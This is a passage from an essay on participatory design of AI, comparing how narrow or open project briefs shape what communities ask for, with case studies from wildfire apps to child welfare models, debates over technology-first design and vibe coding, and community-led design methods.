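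Showing failures has a similar weakness. Tenants who see a chatbot give wrong advice about a gas leak will probably ask for a safer chatbot unless the organisers have also described another way to handle gas leaks. Presenting options without AI therefore seems the most relevant remedy when a project starts from a tool, although the evidence for it is more limited. The organisers would have to present these options seriously, because a polished chatbot demonstration next to a single line reading "hire more staff" would steer people as much as the chatbot alone. Tenants would need comparable information about each option, such as its cost and the likely wait for a repair, and the office would have to be willing to pay for any of them.

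A housing office could run an inexpensive test of how much its workshop introduction affects what tenants ask for. It would first ask all the tenants about their problems and record the answers. Then it would divide them at random into two groups, show one group what AI can do and the other how different landlords have improved repairs without AI, and ask both groups again. Some change in the answers would be reasonable, because the tenants had learned something. But if one group now mostly asked for a chatbot and the other mostly asked for a caretaker, the office would know that its own presentations had shaped the requests.

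## What people ask for when more is left open

Project briefs differ in how much they let participants decide. In some projects, the organisers have already chosen the tool, and participants comment on its features. In others, the organisers assume there will be an AI system but let participants choose its purpose. In still others, the organisers ask about a problem and accept answers that don't involve AI. If starting from a tool hides what people need, they should ask for different things when the brief leaves more for them to decide.

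Seven studies published between 2022 and 2026 allow a rough comparison between narrower and more open projects. People's requests differed between the two, but people in the narrower projects also raised needs that the tool could not meet. The clearest difference was in what the organisers did with those needs afterwards.

### A wildfire app with a settled purpose

In January 2025, wildfires destroyed more than 16,000 structures in and around Los Angeles. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, asked Los Angeles County residents about a proposed smartphone app. Residents would photograph the outside of their homes, and the app would give them a wildfire risk score and advice on lowering it. The researchers had not yet trained a model, so they showed people eight sketched screens with an invented score of 72 out of 100. The app's purpose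 was already set, but decisions about data, privacy and explanations were therefore still open.

Thirty adults completed a survey, seven during a 90-minute online meeting and the rest after watching a recorded presentation. Two-thirds said they would be likely to use the app. Their most common worry was privacy, which 18 of 28 selected, and one person feared that the company would sell the information to insurers. When asked what might stop them from acting on the app's advice, 19 of 29 chose cost and 11 chose restrictions on altering the property. Only one doubted that the advice would reduce the risk.

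Some residents did lack information, since a third did not know which precautions anyone had taken at their home. But when asked in the survey what would keep them using the app, residents also wanted other kinds of information. The most common answer was real-time updates, and one person wanted the app to explain evacuation rules.

The researchers turned these answers into an "AI Value Map", which pairs each finding with requirements for the app. Concerns about privacy led to requirements for a plain-language data policy and a way to delete stored information. Concerns about cost shaped how the app should present its recommendations. This could help some residents if, for instance, the app listed cheap measures first. A grant for fire-resistant roofs would address the cost more directly, but it isn't something designers can build into an app.

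The people hit hardest are missing from the sample. The researchers especially encouraged residents of Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to take part, but only three participants lived in Pasadena and none lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. On average, participants rated their concern about fire in their neighbourhood at 2.4 out of 5. The requirements are provisional, and the researchers plan to refine them through more co-design and a prototype.

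### From registration trouble to an AI assistant

The brief for a project with charities run by Iranian immigrants narrowed as the work went on. In *AMINA*, Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed (2026) began with 27 interviews with leaders and active members of 17 groups in North America and Europe. They asked about fundraising, payments, volunteers and cooperation with other groups, and about how technology and AI helped or hindered each.

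Many of the problems were legal and political. Only 5 of the 17 groups had registered with a government. One group gave up on registering after a lawyer explained that the requirements became stricter once the word "Iran" appeared on the file. PayPal blocked another group's account after donors mentioned Iran in their comments. Most charity fundraising services accept only registered groups, so unregistered groups relied on cash and personal bank accounts. Groups also faced false accusations, such as a Telegram post claiming that one charity had sent $40,000 to a religious institute.

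The interviewees wanted technical help too. One had used a language model to draft a document in two hours, and estimated that the same job would once have taken two months of exchanges with lawyers. Another group depended on an accounting system that a volunteer had built but was too busy to repair.

Mokhberi and colleagues then set four design goals, all for an AI assistant. It would support daily tasks, recognise unregistered groups, counter misinformation, and work for people with limited English or computer skills. In a two-hour session, nine managers, volunteers and donors described what they would expect from it and sketched its features. The researchers built a prototype called AMINA and tried it with seven practitioners.

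The assistant, AMINA, suits some of these needs well. Donors wanted detailed accounts of how charities spent their money, and managers found these reports among their most laborious tasks. The trials suggested that AMINA could reduce this work. It is less suited to the registration problem, because it can help a group fill in forms but cannot change how a regulator or a payment company reacts to the word "Iran". The need for another way to recognise informal groups came up again in the trials.

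All three researchers are immigrants, and the lead researcher has over a decade of experience in charity work and has collaborated with more than 20 groups. Even people who understand a community's problems this well can favour one kind of solution for all of them.

### Bread, gutters and a local language

Ocean View is a township in Cape Town where the apartheid government resettled people it had forced from their homes. *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026) describes three full-day workshops held there between October 2024 and February 2025. Two leaders of a local youth arts organisation helped plan and run the workshops and co-wrote the paper. The organisers assumed that participants would imagine AI systems, but let them decide what the systems would do. Attendance fell from 24 people to 18 and then 12,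 mainly because of caring duties and irregular work.

At the first workshop, participants tried several chatbots and discussed what AI could do for them. Many talked about money. One man said that people in Ocean View could not afford bread every day, and another asked, "R50 towards the robot or R50 towards bread?" (R50 was about $3.)

For the second workshop, the organisers gave each group a "what if" question, asking the farming group to imagine a farm that used AI and internet-connected devices. One member suggested growing plants in roof gutters, where the rain would water them. Another proposed cleaning dishwater and piping it to the crops. Neither idea requires AI, but the group's final design was an AI-powered filtration system. The education group pointed out that Ocean View had only one high school and that many pupils dropped out to support their families. It designed a voice-controlled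 app for lessons and job applications. Such an app could help teenagers study after work, but it would not replace their wages.

At the third workshop, the organisers asked participants to think of local problems and design an AI system to help solve them. One group designed AlvinBot, an offline service that would provide lessons and write CVs. The other designed Dinges, a translator that would speak Afrikaaps, which most participants use at home and some people regard as a dialect of Afrikaans.

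Participants' interest in Afrikaaps is good evidence that they wanted AI for something it could do. They returned to the language at each stage of the design work, and better software can fix the problem that existing software does not understand it. Oluwatuyi and colleagues now plan to develop an Afrikaaps language model and chatbots. The remarks about bread led instead to a recommendation that AI for such communities should be cheap and work offline. The researchers acknowledge that they kept the focus on AI, and they recommend more open-ended prompts so that later projects do not guide people only towards technology.

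The Southampton workshops, in which members of the public built models of AI agents, had a similar brief. At a third workshop, 43 government officials, AI experts and people from industry and charities judged whether the agents were feasible and when they might exist. Schneiders and colleagues invited new people to each workshop, so the makers were not there to explain or defend their ideas. The researchers suggest keeping the same participants throughout in future. Their paper does not describe what the 14 agents were for, so readers learn more about how people's requests were handled than about what they asked for.

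### A clinician's tool becomes a patient's

Participants can sometimes change a tool's purpose after a project has chosen it. A European project was developing a model to help clinicians decide whether heart patients in an emergency department could safely go home. Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues invited 11 people with heart failure to a two-day workshop, after an online course and a webinar on AI (*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, 2026). In the final task, the patients designed their ideal tool.

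They worked in two groups, and both turned the clinician's tool into one for patients. Both wanted it to use information about the whole person as well as test results, and to describe the risk in words with clear next steps instead of a number. They wanted it to withhold predictions it could not make reliably. Because the prediction concerned their own chance of dying, they also added emotional safeguards and let patients choose how much to find out.

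The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because all the patients had taken the same course and followed the same activities. The task also did not include designing a nurse's home visit or a longer hospital stay. Still, the patients changed whom the tool would serve, which is a bigger change than most participants in AI projects get to make. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues write that the designs will feed back into the project, but the patients warned that funding and rules often keep such ideas out of the final tool.

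AI4HF, a European project on AI for heart failure, shows how a request can narrow over time. According to the research news service AlphaGalileo, patients in its early working groups wanted advice when they had symptoms such as breathlessness or swelling, not just another calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death. By the third round, the European Society of Cardiology reports, patients and clinicians were commenting on a first version of the risk prediction tool, particularly its visual design. The developers may have dealt with advice on symptoms separately, but patients have little opportunity to raise it in a discussion of a screen's appearance.

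### Whether to predict at all

Many American child welfare agencies use predictive risk models, which draw on government records to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect. Staff use the scores mostly to help decide which families to investigate. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents whom agencies had investigated and people who worked in the system. The researchers worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use such models at all.

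Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work. Participants then discussed three questions for an hour. Only one question mentioned the models, and the other two were about an ideal system for protecting children. After the discussion, participants wrote down at least four ideas for changing either the models or child welfare itself.

Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would improve outcomes and 5 agreed. Participants suggested smaller caseloads, better training and changes to the law. Several wanted agencies to give money directly to families. One caseworker said that a mother on welfare in California might get $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in the same county got at least $1,000. Others pointed out that money spent on models could pay for housing. One Pennsylvania county had paid its model's developers over $1 million.

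Stapleton and colleagues had no obvious way to get these ideas to an agency, and they admit that agencies have no reason to listen to them. Researchers who work with an agency may have more influence over a model's design, but they usually have to accept the agency's decision to use one. One participant suspected that the model's inventors were using the workshop to anticipate objections, even though the researchers had said they were independent.

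People at a gathering of First Nations communities in Manitoba, Canada, also discussed problems that AI could not solve. The organisers had met community leaders, Elders and health workers for about a year to plan it. *Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) reports that about 70 people met for a day at five round tables to discuss disability and health care. They raised the lack of internet in some areas, access to devices, transport, and services that respect their culture. They also discussed privacy, bias and First Nations control of data, and wanted AI to support human care without replacing it.

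The brief was only partly open, because three of the five tables were about digital health or AI. The record consists of the facilitators' summaries and notes that participants checked, so it is more reliable on which topics mattered than on how many people preferred one topic over another.

### People with a choice who wanted AI

Some participants still wanted AI when the brief was open. In the child welfare workshops, one participant thought that major reforms would take years and that models with the right data could make daily decisions less subjective in the meantime. Two others wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the models, and one of them said, "I just think that there's a place for the tools."

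More participants wanted to use the data to measure how well agencies, caseworkers and foster homes did their jobs. One argued that if an agency had opened six cases on a family, it had failed to help that family six times. Two participants proposed software for teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse. It would advise them when not to make a report, or refer the family to a support service instead. Some also wanted to use predictive models to offer families help, but others feared this would put more families under surveillance.

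The charities' interviews are a less critical example. The interviewees had spent much of their time on legal and political problems, but still wanted AI to help with documents and reports. Like the community organisation that started the farmers' chatbot itself, they had a specific job in mind.

These cases suggest that a yes-or-no question about AI leaves out much of what people want to change. The heart patients wanted a tool for themselves instead of one for their doctors, and some of the parents wanted scrutiny of the agency instead of their families.

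### What happens to needs that do not fit

The table orders six of the studies roughly from the narrowest brief to the most open. It leaves out the Southampton workshops because their paper does not describe the requests.

| Study | What the brief left open | A problem the tool could not solve | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Features of a wildfire app | The cost of protecting a home | A requirement for how the app presents advice |
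| Mokhberi and colleagues | First the charities' work, then features of an AI assistant | Registration and blocked payments | A goal that the assistant recognise informal groups |
| Oluwatuyi and colleagues | The purpose of an AI system | Too little money for food | A recommendation for cheap, offline AI |
| Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues | Whom a prediction tool serves and how | Funding and rules that block patients' ideas | A call for ways to get patients' ideas to developers |
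| Lovo | Priorities in health, disability and digital care | Transport and poor internet coverage | A condition for accessible care |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Whether to use prediction, and what else to do | Poverty and heavy caseloads | Alternatives to prediction |

People in all six studies mentioned money, rules or basic services, even when the brief was narrow. But the brief affected how the findings presented these problems. In the first three studies, a lack of money or legal status became a software specification, while in the last two, the same kinds of shortage were still described as problems for someone to fix.

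Workshops may persuade people to want the tool to some extent, as the experiments on bias towards an interviewer's product suggest. But the man who asked about bread still knew what he needed after spending part of a day trying chatbots.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The studies differ in much more than their briefs, and people might welcome a wildfire app and oppose a child welfare model whatever brief they were given. The wildfire app would give a resident information about her own home, which she could ignore. A child welfare model scores a family that never asked for it, and the agency that receives the score can remove children.

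Two studies about predictive models in child welfare differed in how much they left open. In 2019, Brown and colleagues published a study, carried out with a child welfare agency, that asked families and workers about specific design choices for a model. As Stapleton and colleagues describe it, participants distrusted the existing system and were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions. The researchers recommended more transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable with a model. Stapleton and colleagues later asked broader questions. Their participants also distrusted the system, but this study led to proposals for doing without a model. This fits the pattern in the table, but the two studies had different participants, and the account of the earlier one comes from Stapleton and colleagues, who wanted to show how their study improved on it.

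Recruitment could also explain some of the results. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 participants through an organisation for parents affected by the system, and such parents may be more critical than others. Across all participants, 26 said they did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions and only one said they did. Surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change in opinion, so participants seem to have arrived with their objections, although a study of this size could miss a small change.

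The heart patients and the last Ocean View workshop each produced only two designs, so one persuasive member could have determined half of either group's results.

Finally, researchers choose what to report. For the second Ocean View workshop, they set aside ideas unrelated to the design each group eventually chose. Stapleton and colleagues left out some themes about child welfare that did not concern predictive models or future design work. Even in the most open study, then, the technology partly determined what readers would learn.

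### An experiment that varies only the brief

None of these seven studies varied the brief while keeping the people, the subject and the methods the same. The charities project came closest, because it gave the same community an open brief and then a narrow one. But its second stage was meant to build on the first, and projects normally get more specific as they go on.

A housing office could run a proper test with 180 tenants in 30 groups of six. It would assign each group at random to one of three briefs, with ten groups for each:

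- Improve the chatbot that takes repair requests.
- Decide what an AI system for repairs should do.
- Improve repairs by any means.

Only the task would differ between groups. They would all have the same facilitators, amount of time, and information about AI and its alternatives, including what each option costs.

Before the discussion, each tenant would privately write down her main problem with repairs. The group would then agree on a proposal. Afterwards, each tenant would privately divide an imaginary £100,000 among the same options, such as a better chatbot, software to sort requests, another plumber and a caretaker. This last step is essential because groups allowed to discuss only a chatbot will propose changes to it.

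If the brief only limits what people can propose, the groups' proposals will differ but the private budgets will be similar. The office could then avoid much of the harm by asking every workshop an open question at the end and publishing the answers. If the brief also changes what people want, tenants who discussed the chatbot will put more money into it. An open question at the end would then come too late, and the office would have to start with the problem.

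Members of a group influence one another, so the researchers should compare groups instead of individual tenants. Suppose that 8 of the 10 groups with the open brief put more money into staff than into software, but only 2 of the 10 with the chatbot brief do. If the brief made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If the counts were 6 and 4 instead, the figure would be about 66%, so the office would need many more groups to detect a small effect.

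Using real money would also help, because tenants who doubt that the office will act on their answers have little reason to choose carefully between a plumber and a chatbot.

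## The case for starting from a technology

An open brief can produce requests that nobody involved can meet. Many technologies that people now depend on came from inventors who never asked anyone what they needed. Some designers and philosophers defend starting from a technology, or doubt that wider participation is worth the effort. They raise serious points that critics of technocentric projects have to answer.

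### Inventors who never asked

Don Norman, a design researcher who once worked at Apple, made the historical argument in *Technology First, Needs Last* (2010). Researchers in his field study people's lives to discover needs that products could meet. Norman argued that such studies improve existing products but have played no part in great breakthroughs such as the aeroplane, the telephone, the internet and text messaging. He called this conclusion "disconcerting" because it conflicted with his field's approach. Inventors build what technology has just made possible, most of their inventions fail, and a need for the survivors develops over decades. Thomas Edison, for example, started a phonograph company within months of inventing the machine and announced that he had created the paperless office. Much later, a competitor, Emile Berliner, had the idea of using it to play recorded music.

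Norman's list is weak evidence against studying needs. Design research did not exist as a profession when the telephone and the aeroplane were invented, so its absence from their history means little. He also chose only successes. He puts the failure rate of radical innovations at 90% to 95%, and has heard credible estimates of 97%, but gives no rate for products that began with a need.

Even if Norman is right about inventions, a public service is in a different position from an investor. Suppose that 95% of radical products fail, independently of one another. An investor who backs 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one success, which may pay for all the failures. A housing office that adopts one has a 5% chance of success, and its tenants have to live with the result. Unlike the phonograph, which people could ignore, the product may be a tenant's only way to report a leak.

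Most public bodies are not inventing anything in Norman's sense. The developers of language models did not need a request from a tenants' association to begin, but an office that buys a repairs chatbot is applying an existing kind of product. Norman writes that research with customers is valuable at that point and that most gains come from small improvements, so by his account the office should study its tenants. The phonograph's inventor was wrong about what it would be used for, which is also a reason to let participants change a technology's purpose.

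### Asking for what one does not know exists

A more practical defence is that people cannot ask for a technology they have never heard of. The Scandinavian tradition accepts this. Elmqvist and colleagues explain that one of its principles is mutual learning, in which designers learn about people's work while those people learn what technology could do for them.

Some designers go further and begin with the technology. In 1999, Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill described "matchmaking", in which a team takes a technical capability and searches systematically for people who might benefit from it. A laboratory with good speech recognition might approach court reporters, deaf students and social workers who write up home visits, then work with whichever group gains most. If speech recognition is no use to the social workers, the laboratory can try the students. A community project funded to build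 something for one housing estate can't switch to another group, so its choice of technology should stay open.

In *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) combined matchmaking with research into needs. Their team of 22 data scientists, designers and healthcare experts wanted to find uses for records from 39 American intensive care units. The team held two brainstorming workshops, each lasting two hours and involving 15 to 17 members.

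| | First workshop | Second workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clinicians' problems, such as the burden of documentation | Things AI can do, with everyday examples such as spam filters |
| Technical limits | The team set them aside | The team chose examples in which a moderately accurate model is still useful |
| A typical idea | Predict when a nurse and a physician will disagree | Separate very sick patients from those who need many time-consuming procedures, to balance nurses' work |
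| The team's assessment | Most ideas were hard to build, and about half seemed useful | More ideas were easy to build and potentially valuable |

Few of the second workshop's ideas would work with the records the team had, so at a third workshop the team went through 12 ideas that the records could support and asked whether a "simpler, dumber version" of each would do. One early idea, predicting whether a patient could safely come off a ventilator, would have needed excellent data and a very accurate model. The team replaced it with predicting whether a patient was ready for the routine tests that come before that decision, where a mistake matters less. The clinicians also warned that nurses' recorded sedation scores were unreliable, which the data scientists could not have learned from the data.

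Designers from the team then showed sketches of the idea to 11 nurses and respiratory therapists who had not been involved. The clinicians thought it would help them plan their work, though some would not trust an algorithm to rank patients and wanted a physician to check the order.

The study is encouraging evidence that examples of what AI can do help experts think of systems that a team could build. But practice from the first workshop may explain some of the improvement in the second. The designers who ran the workshops also saw more improvement than the data scientists and clinicians did, who found the second workshop repetitive and needed the lead researcher to explain how the ideas had got better.

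The team also criticized the first workshop because some of its ideas "did not require AI". This is a reasonable criticism in a project that exists to find uses for a dataset, but for a hospital that wants to improve its care, such an idea might be the best one from the workshop. One physician said that urgent antibiotics sometimes had not arrived two hours after they were ordered. The team considered predicting which drugs a unit would need, predicting delivery times and catching dosing errors. Another physician later suggested inviting someone from the pharmacy and someone from hospital management. These people might have known whether the pharmacy simply needed more staff. Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge that patients did not take part either.

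Knowing what a model can do does not guarantee a useful product. Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025), in *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, began by picking tasks they assumed pre-trained models could handle, including analysing tables, scanning CVs and commenting on posters. All their attempts failed, and most of the prototypes made more work for people. Newer models would probably analyse tables better. But Park and colleagues also doubted that people would accept a model's opinion of their posters, and greater accuracy might not change that. They stopped asking what models can do and instead studied 85 applications that other researchers had already got working.

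According to *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026), teams that start from a technology know that they can build their product but may struggle to fit it to what people need, while teams that start from users may propose things that nobody can build or that do not need AI. A proposal that does not need AI is not a problem for a community, though one that nobody can build is. People do need to learn what AI can do before they choose, but the organisers can teach them without having already chosen AI.

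### The cost of taking part

Himmelreich (2022) raises a different objection in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, which opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wide participation uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, duplicates existing forms of government, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

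*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out and then replies to Himmelreich's argument that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to less well-informed decisions. Participation can be justified when an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things in its own right. A court, for example, has power over a defendant with or without software, so the court, not the software, needs democratic control.

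A long participatory process can take a lot of participants' time. If 12 tenants meet for two hours a month, they give up 288 hours in a year, and some have less time to spare than others. Half the people at the first Ocean View workshop had dropped out by the third, so a long process may end up involving mostly people with free time.

Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is burdensome and that not everybody should be involved in everything, so they would have groups send representatives. But they reject the claim that AI is not coercive. Medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily, they argue, that nobody in a modern society can opt out. They also think the effects of AI are inseparable from those of society, because developers build values into a system, for instance when they define what counts as fair. In their view, participation is worth the burden if participants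 gain real control, including the power to refuse a system.

This reply is stronger for a child welfare model than for a repairs chatbot. Nobody can avoid AI altogether, which is a reason for public control of AI in general, but it does not show that the chatbot deserves 288 hours of tenants' time. Families, however, cannot opt out of being scored by the child welfare model. Himmelreich could answer that the agency had power over those families before it had a model. But the model changes which families the agency investigates, and somebody has to authorise that change.

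Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) gave another answer at the same conference. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, they argue that developers who listen to the people they affect are treating them as equals, which matters even if the system doesn't improve. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm divided goods. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, but having the option made people think the division was fairer. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may just have become convinced that the algorithm had found the best division. The result could also appeal to an office that wants tenants to feel heard without changing anything, which is why Wielinga and Buijsman insist that decision-makers be willing to act on what people tell them.

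The dispute continues. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) list eight common arguments against democratizing AI that they consider mistaken, though they allow that democratizing it may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's position is not really a defence of starting from a tool. Councillors could start from the need without holding a workshop if they compared a chatbot with hiring two more plumbers and voted in public. If participation takes a lot of time and effort, the wording of a chatbot's replies is also a poor use of it once the office has signed the contract. His argument therefore counts more against late consultation than against an early meeting about what to buy.

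It does depend on elected bodies making these decisions, but a housing office may buy software without the council discussing it. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* raises the further difficulty that AI already influences the democratic processes that are supposed to control it.

### A team that makes one thing

An AI team can argue that it should offer the technology it knows, just as a visiting dentist offers dentistry without first asking a village what it needs most. People who don't need the service can decline it. The intensive care team, for example, dropped some ideas that involved language processing or computer vision because they did not match its members' interests and expertise. A team that took on work outside its expertise would probably do it badly.

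An honest, limited offer can also be better than a falsely open one. The Bhil villagers whom Mosse studied distrusted visitors who would not say what they had come to provide. If a laboratory tells a tenants' association, "We make software that transcribes speech, and we will leave if you have no use for it," the tenants can decide whether the software is useful to them.

But the tenants must be able to say no, which is harder to arrange than honesty. Groups that depend on grants may accept a project they do not want, especially if funders pay only for AI. No single team can change how funders divide their money, but it can record which groups decline its offer. If none ever has, the offer may be exceptionally useful, but groups may also find it hard to refuse.

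### When software becomes cheap

The argument from specialisation depends on the assumption that making software takes specialists, which is becoming less true. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI model writes the code. More capable coding agents plan the work, run the program and correct their own mistakes.

Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, describe a "long tail" of problems in medicine that are too small or unusual for a company to take on, such as making a web page that gives a patient a personal medication schedule after an operation. Charities have similar problems. *Social3Source* (2026) notes that standard products often assume a different kind of organisation, and that some groups must, for instance, protect the identities of volunteers who could face state violence. According to research cited by Mokhberi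 and colleagues, charity workers already get by with "homebrew databases".

Such people can now start from their own problem. In a 2026 article on ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, a non-engineer in the field describes a month of building tools with coding agents. The author had wanted a tool that matches draft proposals to grants for fifteen years, and built a working version in an afternoon. Another tool helps families screen a relative for early signs of dementia and take the results to a doctor. The author, whose mother was diagnosed too late for the available drugs, built it in days, with about $100 a month in subscriptions. The article advises foundations about to pay $250,000 for a custom platform to have a programme officer spend a week on a prototype first.

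Projects can also start from a tool even when people don't need engineers' help. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a woman who is not a programmer builds an app for managing school trips, a real problem for her and her colleagues. She worked entirely in Romanian and got what she wanted despite the model's significant mistakes. But she made the app as the high point of an online Google course, after more than 20 other exercises with Google's AI, so she had the tool before she chose the need.

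If a program that once cost $250,000 now costs $1,200 a year, while a plumber costs as much as ever, an office will also find it even easier to approve the program. But the dementia tool shows that cheap software can leave the causes of a problem in place. The article attributes missed diagnoses to fifteen-minute appointments, poor payment for screening and the lack of a standard procedure after a positive result. A family with a well-prepared document may get more out of the appointment, but it still lasts fifteen minutes. However, an office can abandon a prototype it spent a week on more easily than software it has contracted for three years.

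The person who builds a tool is often not the person it affects. A surgeon who makes a medication schedule understands the ward better than a software company does, but patients have to follow the schedule at home and may have had no say in it. The model also influences the result. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) explains that a first request is usually vague, so the model assumes the layout, the functions and even some of the content. The user then reacts to a finished page, much as workshop participants react to a prototype.

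Safety is a smaller obstacle than it was. The ICTworks article cites a 2025 test in which 45% of AI-written code samples contained security flaws, but *Good vibes, bad vendors* describes the models of February 2026 as "a sea change in reliability", so the figure probably overstates the present risk. Somebody still has to look after each program. Ong and colleagues would let clinicians rely on their own testing for a personal tool that uses no patient data and doesn't affect clinical decisions. For a tool that a whole department uses, such as a rota, they want a second person to check the logic and a named person to maintain it. They advise against using vibe coding alone for anything that could harm a patient if it failed. Like the ICTworks author, they are early adopters describing what worked, and nobody knows how many similar tools have been abandoned by their makers.

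General-purpose assistants are different because people may be using one long before a workshop. A member of one of the Iranian immigrant charities had already drafted a legal document with a language model when the researchers arrived. Organisers have less reason to open with a demonstration when participants know from their own work what AI does well and badly, but these participants may also think of AI first out of habit.

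The greatest change for tenants may be that they can build tools themselves. A tenants' association could make its own log of repair requests in a weekend and use it to show the office how long people wait. It would need much less technical help than the Norwegian unions, which needed researchers and a public grant to investigate their employers' systems. But it would still depend on the office for official repair records and for any decision to hire a plumber.

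### When a technology-first start is defensible

It is reasonable to start from a technology if the people it affects lose little by refusing it and the people who chose it bear most of the cost of a mistake. In practice, this comes down to four conditions:

- The organisers say at the outset what they have already chosen, and repeat it when they report the results.
- People can decline without losing a service, or money or goodwill that they depend on.
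- Somebody has checked that the tool would meet a real need if it worked perfectly, and has compared it with other ways to spend the same money.
- The organisers can afford to abandon the tool, and a named person is responsible for maintaining it or shutting it down.

The school trips app passes easily, provided the woman's colleagues can still plan trips without it. The intensive care idea passes in part. The nurses and therapists confirmed that it would be useful, but the study was designed to find uses for AI, so it could not establish whether another respiratory therapist would be more useful.

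A child welfare model fails the second condition, however open its developers are, because a family cannot refuse to be scored. Himmelreich's preference for public institutions is most persuasive here. If individuals cannot refuse, a body that answers to them has to decide whether to use a model, and it must be free to decide against one.

Tenants who dislike the repairs chatbot can ring the office instead if it keeps a staffed telephone line, and the office can tell from the number of calls how many do. They lose that option if the office closes the line to pay for the chatbot.

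## Design methods that start from the community

A tenants' association that can build its own repair log still has to find out whether its members need one. Participatory designers and researchers in neighbouring fields have developed ways to find this out before anyone chooses a tool. The table describes five methods in idealised form, though real projects often combine several.

| Method | Who usually begins | Order of work | When technology enters | What can end the work |
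|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-based participatory research | A community group and researchers together | Agree on a question, gather evidence, interpret it together, act on it | If the question calls for it | Either partner withdraws |
| Need-finding before a commitment to build | Whoever is thinking of building or buying something | Study people's needs, compare possible responses, decide whether to build | After the comparison | No technology would meet the need |
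| Asset-based design | Residents, or a designer working with them | List the skills, resources and networks people already have, choose a goal, add what is missing | To fill a gap | People can reach the goal with what they have |
| Design justice | A group already working on the problem | Join the group, look for what already works, then support it or add to it | After the search for existing solutions | The group prefers what it already does |
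| Infrastructuring | An existing group and its supporters | Build up skills, contacts and resources, then support what the group does with them | Whenever the group finds a use for it | The group no longer wants the support |

The last column describes good reasons to stop. Whether anyone can enforce them depends on who holds formal power over the project.

### How the methods differ

Community-based participatory research, which is common in public health, makes residents and researchers partners at every stage, including the choice of question. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a related approach in an air pollution project, where residents wanted evidence of smoke from factories. The residents decided which parts of the camera images the software should check, and the researchers built the residents' knowledge of how the smoke behaved into the model.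 Residents also chose a model that raised few false alarms over one that caught every puff of smoke, because they wanted to identify severe violations quickly. The software can only detect smoke, so a person still has to check whether a factory has broken the law, although in the researchers' experience people often hope that the software will establish this.

Companies often use need-finding to choose a product's features. *Need-based design of AI systems*, a short statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), says that anyone who wants to build or adopt a technology should first study people's needs thoroughly and make sure that the technology addresses them. This applies to a housing office that buys a chatbot as well as to the company that makes it. The weakness is that the organisation that wants the tool usually conducts the study, and it can choose questions that support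 its plan. For example, a housing office that hopes to buy a chatbot can ask tenants about "communication problems", which it will certainly find, and use the answers to justify the purchase.

Asset-based design starts from what people have instead of what they lack. Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026), in *Towards Designing for Resilience*, describe it as building on shared knowledge, resources and peer support to reach goals that matter to the community. In a damp block of flats, the assets might include a retired plasterer, a caretaker who knows which pipes leak, and a busy group chat. The landlord might then leave the repairs to the plasterer, so an inventory of assets should also record who has a duty to do the work.

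Infrastructuring means supporting a group's capacity to act over many years. For tenants, this could involve training two members to read repair records, getting monthly figures from the council and paying for a meeting room. It might also include software, but the group could stop using a program and carry on without it. The textbook from the Norwegian union project served a similar purpose.

Design justice is a set of values more than a procedure. The Design Justice Network, a community of designers and activists, distilled it into ten principles, which Lupetti and colleagues used to assess research on participatory AI. In paraphrase, they are:

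1. Design should sustain, heal and empower communities, and help to free them from exploitation.
2. The people whom the outcome directly affects should have the central voice.
3. The effect on the community matters more than the designer's intentions.
4. Change comes from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process, not just at the end of one.
5. The designer is a facilitator, not an expert.
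6. Everyone is an expert on their own experience and has something to contribute.
7. Designers share their knowledge and tools with the community.
8. The results should last, and the community should lead and control them.
9. Solutions should not exploit anyone, and should reconnect people with the earth and one another.
10. Before seeking a new solution, designers look for what already works in the community, and they honour traditional, indigenous and local knowledge.

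The tenth principle is the most direct answer to technocentric design, because under it designers consider existing practice first. In a booklet, the Design Justice Network (2017) advised designers to approach groups already working on an issue and to learn the history of organising there. It suggested that designers could help by running meetings or providing child care as well as by designing. For example, a designer concerned about damp in rented homes might spend the first few months looking after children at tenants' meetings.

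The second and tenth principles can conflict. A village meeting may be a long-standing local practice that works well for the families who dominate it. Designers following the tenth principle would build on the meeting, while those following the second would ask who stays away.

### From language revival to speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a radio and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. Since 1990 it has broadcast in Māori to help revive the language, and has recorded elders and community events. Late in this long project, in 2018, volunteers recorded 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days.

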